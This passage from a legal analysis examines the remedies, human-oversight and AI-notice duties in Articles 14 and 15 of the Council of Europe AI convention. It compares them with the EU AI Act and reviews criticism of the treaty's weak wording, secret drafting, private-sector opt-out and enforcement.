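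Another argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy in its account of fairness. On this view, the reviewer's role is to hear the tenant and answer for the decision, even if the program would have reached the right result. Software cannot be answerable to her as an official can, even if it could take in her explanation, correct the score and make better predictions.

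This ground also fits Article 15(1) better than risk reduction does, because many legal systems already entitle people to a hearing before an authority decides against them. However, it supports review on request, not human approval of every output.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act legally requires much of what paragraph 103 recommends, although Article 14 does not yet apply. Amoroso notes that paragraph 103 and recital 73 of the Act share several nearly identical phrases, and finds it plausible that this is because the European Commission took part in both negotiations.

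Under the Act, providers (those who develop a system) must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

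The article does not entitle the tenant to have anyone re-examine her refusal. Awareness of automation bias may also be of little help to a caseworker with eighty files to close by Friday. Amoroso notes that neither Article 14 nor the Explanatory Report deals with such pressures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) more practically suggests training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers.

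### When people must know that they are dealing with AI

Under Article 15(2), each Party "shall seek to ensure" that people interacting with an AI system are told that they are doing so, "as appropriate for the context". A Party must therefore make a genuine effort but does not guarantee the result. However, Article 15(2) has no significance threshold. The December 2023 draft included, in brackets, a limit to systems that take or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. The final text has no such limit, so notice can be due even if a chatbot makes no decisions.

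According to paragraph 104 of the Explanatory Report, the main purpose of notice is to avoid manipulation and deception. The paragraph excludes situations where notice would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some law enforcement, and those where the use of AI is obvious from the context.

The drafters give a chatbot on a government website as an example of a system that would probably require notice. If a tenant starts a chat with a caseworker and the chatbot takes over halfway, she should learn of it at that point, because a notice on the home page would not tell her whether the caseworker or the chatbot was answering.

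The law enforcement exclusion covers an undercover police system that poses online as a buyer of stolen goods, because nobody would sell to it after being told it was an AI system. It does not cover a chatbot through which the public reports burglaries, since the chatbot works just as well when people know what it is. The undercover system is still subject to other rules, such as the right to a fair trial under the ECHR, which prohibits the police from inciting people to commit offences.

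Visitors don't need to be told that they are dealing with an AI system when this is obvious, as with a cartoon robot on a screen in the housing office. But it may not be obvious to a young child or to a blind person who only hears the voice. Article 18 requires Parties to take due account of the specific needs of children and persons with disabilities, so a spoken notice might still be necessary.

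The case for notice is strongest when an AI system phones a citizen. If the city's system calls the tenant about a missing document in a natural-sounding voice, she has no visual cue that it is an AI, and she did not choose the channel. The call should begin with the notice, before she answers questions about her income. If a human caller reads out sentences that a program suggests, the tenant is interacting with a human, so Article 15(2) probably does not apply.

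The same is true of a letter that an AI system drafts and an official signs. Paragraph 104 is about "direct human interaction" with a system, and someone reading a letter is not interacting with the program that drafted it. This probably holds even if the official signs the letter without reading it, though the city may then owe the recipient information under Article 14, because the program may have made the decision. If she replies by email and the program answers automatically in the official's name, she is interacting with it and should be told.

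Notice under Article 15(2) is therefore separate from disclosure under Article 14 that AI informed a decision. A chatbot that only gives opening hours requires notice but not disclosure. The tenant's fraud score may require disclosure even though she never interacted with the program.

Article 8 also requires labelling of AI-made content. If the city publishes a synthetic video of its mayor explaining the benefit rules, viewers do not interact with a system and no decision is made, but they could mistake the video for a real recording. The Explanatory Report suggests labels or watermarks (recognisable signals embedded in the content) where these techniques are available and have proved effective.

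Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which already applies, is firmer than Article 15(2) of the Convention. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI system. This is not required where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises, subject to safeguards, to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, unless the public can use them to report an offence.

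Both instruments would therefore probably treat the undercover buyer and the burglary chatbot the same way, if the law authorises the undercover system. But Article 50(1) binds the provider. If the city buys a chatbot with a built-in notice and switches the notice off, the Convention's duty applies more directly, because it covers how public authorities use AI systems as well as how companies build them.

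## How strong the two articles are

Articles 14 and 15 impose six duties of unequal strength:

| Duty | Verb | Threshold | Who judges whether it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedies, Article 14(1) | "shall adopt or maintain measures" | A human rights violation for which the Party's international obligations require a remedy | National authorities and courts; for ECHR states, ultimately the European Court of Human Rights |
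| Documenting and passing on information, Article 14(2)(a) | "shall adopt or maintain measures" | The system has the potential to significantly affect human rights | Each Party |
| Enough information to contest a decision, Article 14(2)(b) | "shall adopt or maintain measures" | As above, and the system made or substantially informed the decision | Each Party, which also defines "substantially informed" |
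| Complaint to an authority, Article 14(2)(c) | "shall adopt or maintain measures" | None | Not applicable |
| Procedural safeguards, Article 15(1) | "shall ensure" | The system significantly impacts on human rights | Each Party |
| Notice of dealing with an AI system, Article 15(2) | "shall seek to ensure" | None, but only "as appropriate for the context" | Not stated; in practice, each Party |

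The Parties' power to judge the two thresholds comes from the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, not from the treaty itself.

Article 15(1) has the firmest wording ("shall ensure"), but it takes nearly all its content from other law. The information duties in Article 14 have more content of their own, but they require each Party only to "adopt or maintain measures". If a city ignores a national law on documenting AI systems, the Party can argue that it has met its duty by maintaining that law. The argument is weak, because the measures must "ensure" that the systems are documented, though the wording of Article 15(1) would have left less room for it.

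### Wording that leaves much to states

On 11 March 2024, the day the negotiators began their last plenary meeting, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned that the draft could prove a "missed opportunity". The EDPS, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions and had taken part in the EU's delegation, accepted that national legal systems need some flexibility, but thought that the draft's general and "largely declarative" provisions would inevitably lead Parties to apply the treaty differently. Under Article 14, for example, one Party might decide that a fraud score substantially informs a refusal whenever the caseworker has seen it, and another only when the file contains no other reason. The tenant whom the city refused housing benefit after a score of 87 might then be able to contest the refusal in one country but not in the other.

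Two days later the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked for an explicit right to an effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions. Article 14(1) provides for remedies, within the limits of existing obligations, but neither article mentions human review.

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gave its opinion on 18 April. In *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly proposed naming courts or judicial review in Article 14(2)(c) or its commentary, and human review in Article 15(1). It also thought the text could have been clearer that governments using AI in procedures leading to binding decisions must tell citizens so. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without either amendment.

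The amendment on courts would have changed little, because Ævarsdóttir, who prepared the Assembly's opinion, meant it to apply only where a Party's existing obligations already required a court. Human review mattered more, since even a bare mention of it in the treaty's text would have given the tenant an argument. Ævarsdóttir also worried that readers might take the significance threshold to mean that lesser effects on people's rights never require human review.

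Stoyanova objects to that threshold because it creates two tiers of harm. Human rights law requires a remedy for minor and serious interferences alike, and severity affects only how robust the procedure must be. For example, a city library might use a program that guesses borrowers' interests from their loans and shows the guesses to staff. This may interfere with their private life, but too slightly for Article 14(2) to apply. A borrower would keep any remedy she has under the ECHR, but the Convention would not require anyone to document the program for her, even though that information might help her use the remedy.

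The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, also criticised the wording of Article 15(2) and wanted "ensure" instead of "seek to ensure". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented the Conference in the negotiations, mocked the phrase in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) and compared the treaty to an "(empty) eggshell". Ævarsdóttir, discussing the same phrase in Article 5, argued for reading it in the light of the treaty's purpose, which is to "ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights. That reading may leave a Party fewer excuses for failing to notify people, but Article 15(1) uses "shall ensure", so the difference in wording looks deliberate.

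Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection. The 2022 draft required a legal basis for AI systems in the public sector and a prior check that their use was necessary and proportionate. She reads this as implying that such use always interferes with human rights. The January 2023 draft applied similar conditions only to interferences resulting from systems that substantially informed decisions, and the July draft dropped the provision.

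But she denies that abstract duties must be weaker than detailed ones, and supports this with the AI Act. A system in one of the Act's sensitive fields escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares an assessment. A program that reads applicants' incomes from their payslips might qualify. The Convention has no such list of exits. If the program regularly misreads the payslips of people with several employers, and they lose benefits as a result, a Party could hardly deny that it has the potential to significantly affect their rights. (The tenant's fraud score could not use the Act's exit, because the Act always treats systems in these fields that profile people as high-risk.)

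This is a good reason to doubt that the more detailed law protects people better, but it does not address the EDPS's concern about divergence. Stoyanova herself asks who decides whether an effect is significant, whether information is sufficient and whether a system substantially informed a decision. Until Parties or courts settle these questions, people in different countries may have quite different rights under the same provisions.

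### Drafting behind closed doors

Critics also accuse the negotiators of softening the treaty in secret to win over non-European states, especially the United States. Much of the secrecy is documented. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, according to the Explanatory Report, but only potential Parties could attend the drafting group. Ævarsdóttir, who followed the plenary meetings for the Assembly, reports that the drafting group settled some final compromises so late that the plenary had no time for meaningful debate. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, criticised the move away from the plan to involve outside groups. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, had defended confidentiality in early 2023, arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public.

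The committee that prepared the negotiations recommended a text that states outside Europe could easily join. Ævarsdóttir writes that some negotiating states would not accept equal coverage of public bodies and companies, but does not name those states.

The evidence about what particular states demanded is thinner. Stoyanova cites a civil society statement and a report by the news site Euractiv for the claim that the United States and others diluted the safeguards and had civil society excluded from the drafting, but she cautions that the influence of individual states is difficult to document. An open letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, urged Washington to seek exceptions for itself rather than ask other countries to "sacrifice safeguards". The letter is evidence of what its signatories believed the American position was, but it is weaker evidence than a record of that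 position. Secondary accounts also need checking. CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty* (2024) says the EDPS feared pressure from foreign business interests, but the EDPS's statement of 11 March mentions no such pressure.

None of this evidence shows who weakened Articles 14 and 15. The best-documented dispute was about private companies, and a European government may have wanted human review out of Article 15 as much as the United States did. The secrecy still makes the articles harder to interpret, because a court can see that the right to human review disappeared from the drafts but cannot look up whether the states rejected it or thought the general wording on safeguards already covered it.

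### Private companies

In March 2024, civil society organisations warned in an open letter (ECNL, 2024) that some states wanted to let Parties leave companies out of the treaty, which would give companies "a free pass". The final text lets each Party decide whether to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The Parliamentary Assembly called this "a significant loophole" and pointed out that human rights law already obliges states to protect people against abuses by private actors.

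Ævarsdóttir describes how the negotiators arrived at this choice. In December 2023, one option still covered public and private actors equally, while others required only appropriate or progressive steps for companies. Shortly before the last plenary, new options would have covered companies unless a Party opted out, and Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out under strict conditions. The final version does not cover companies by default. A Party that declares it will use other measures does not have to justify an exception, because the treaty treats both choices as equally proper.

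A Party must still address the risks that companies' AI systems create and report on what it has done. The negotiators added this duty as part of the compromise on scope. The drafters also expect Parties that choose other measures to develop their approach over time.

These conditions reduce the problem but do not remove it. In a country that relies on a voluntary code for lenders, a rejected loan applicant could still sue for discrimination, but she might be unable to prove it without the information in Article 14(2). The critics are largely right on this point. They could make the same criticism about national security, where, as Ævarsdóttir notes, a Party that uses the exclusion does not even have to report on it.

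### Enforcement

The Convention gives individuals no way to complain to an international body. Someone who believes a Party has breached Article 14 or 15 must turn to that Party's own courts and authorities. If two Parties disagree about the Convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, but it names no court to decide the dispute.

The Conference of the Parties is responsible for international follow-up under Article 23. Its members represent the governments whose compliance is in question. The Conference can identify problems, exchange information, propose amendments, help Parties settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. A recommendation on what "substantially informed"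 means would partly address the EDPS's concern.

The Conference has no fixed timetable for meetings. The Secretary General convenes it when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so one government that keeps objecting can delay them.

Under Article 24, each Party reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report covers what the Party has done about both public authorities and private actors. Since the Conference decides the format, a government might have to state how many people complained about AI systems and what happened to their complaints, or might only have to name the relevant statute.

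Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit power to review how Parties implement the treaty, but believes the powers to identify problems and make recommendations are enough. Kleijssen is optimistic because similar committees helped turn the Council's conventions on data protection and cybercrime into global benchmarks. Those examples suggest that follow-up without sanctions can work, at least where governments want it to.

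At national level, the bodies under Article 26 oversee compliance. Two European networks had pressed for stronger oversight bodies: ENNHRI, whose members are national human rights institutions, and Equinet, which brings together equality bodies. In their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they called for "robust and independent oversight and enforcement" on behalf of more than 60 public bodies. According to Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe*, they wanted national authorities that could investigate, handle individual complaints, issue decisions and, where appropriate, impose sanctions. They also proposed replacing the Conference with a committee that would include these authorities and take advice from experts.

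The negotiators weakened the provisions on supervision over successive drafts, as Stoyanova shows. The 2022 version provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. The January 2023 draft removed the bans, the July draft replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms", and the December draft dropped the reference to supervision. Article 26 now requires oversight bodies to have the necessary powers but does not specify them. By contrast, supervisory authorities under Convention 108+ can issue decisions on violations, impose administrative sanctions and take part in legal proceedings.

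Stoyanova also points out that the Convention does not connect these bodies with Articles 14 and 15, and that only the commentary suggests people may complain to them. She adds that the commentary describes independence as distance from the executive and the legislature, and does not mention distance from companies.

The European Court of Human Rights could make up for some of this. It does not apply the AI convention, but it regularly draws on other treaties, including those of the Council of Europe, when it interprets the ECHR. Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help develop human rights law in this way, and cites the legal scholar J. Ziller, who thinks the Court will probably use the convention as an aid to interpretation.

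After losing in the national courts, the tenant might complain to the Strasbourg court that she had no effective remedy because the city never explained the 87. Article 13 of the ECHR does not specify what information a person needs in such a case. The Court could look to Article 14(2)(b) of the AI convention and hold that a remedy is not effective if the applicant cannot learn enough to contest the decision. That judgment would bind her state under the ECHR, even if the state had never joined the AI convention.

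It is uncertain how far the Court would go, since it had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system when Stoyanova wrote in 2025. She considered its judgments on mass surveillance and facial recognition the closest. The route is also unavailable to people in Canada, Japan or the United States, which are not bound by the ECHR. And a government could cite the treaty in its defence, for example by arguing that states considered a right to human review and left it out. Article 21 prevents the Convention from reducing existing rights, but the argument might still persuade judges who are deciding whether to extend a right.

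### What the articles add to existing law

A last criticism, which CADE reports, is that the treaty mostly reaffirms existing practice. The Explanatory Report gives this some support. It disclaims new human rights obligations, and its commentary on Article 14 describes Parties as applying "existing frameworks" to AI. But paragraph 101 uses the phrase "specific new obligations".

The information duties in Article 14(2) add more to existing law than Articles 14(1) and 15(1), which mainly refer back to it. The information duties can require a state to change its law, even though they do not create a new human right.

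The Swiss Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) compared Swiss law with the Convention in *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024) to see what Switzerland would have to change. It concluded that existing rules would allow only partial adoption of the Convention. Additions seemed necessary, especially to make AI systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and ensure oversight.

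This is good evidence against the claim that the treaty changes nothing, because Switzerland already has data protection law and is bound by the ECHR. It is weaker evidence about Articles 14 and 15, because a gap in transparency may also concern Article 8, and a gap in oversight may also concern Article 26. The analysis also left out cantonal and municipal law, so it does not show what a Swiss city would owe the tenant.

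In February 2025 the Swiss government announced that it wanted to ratify the Convention. In a paper prepared for an October workshop on implementation, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), the Federal Office of Justice found that the impact assessments required by Swiss data protection law do not satisfy Article 16 on their own, because they do not cover systems that process no personal data and do not necessarily cover every relevant right. A similar gap could arise under Article 14. If a program ranks neighbourhoods for housing repairs without using personal data, data protection law would not require anyone to document it, but Article 14 might.

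The size of the change also depends on political choices. BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a Swiss overview, describes three ways of implementing the treaty. A minimal version would place more extensive duties on the state than on private actors, and a broader one would treat them similarly. A third would follow the AI Act, which could ease Swiss companies' access to the EU market but would also bring dense regulation.

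At the end of the last plenary, ENNHRI objected to the convention's treatment of companies and national security, its weak oversight and phrases such as "seek to ensure". But it welcomed "some possibility to lodge a complaint" under Article 14, as well as the convention's attention to human dignity and autonomy and its references to public consultation. The complaint clause may matter most in countries where no authority yet accepts complaints about AI systems, because a Party would have to give an existing body that task or set up a new one.
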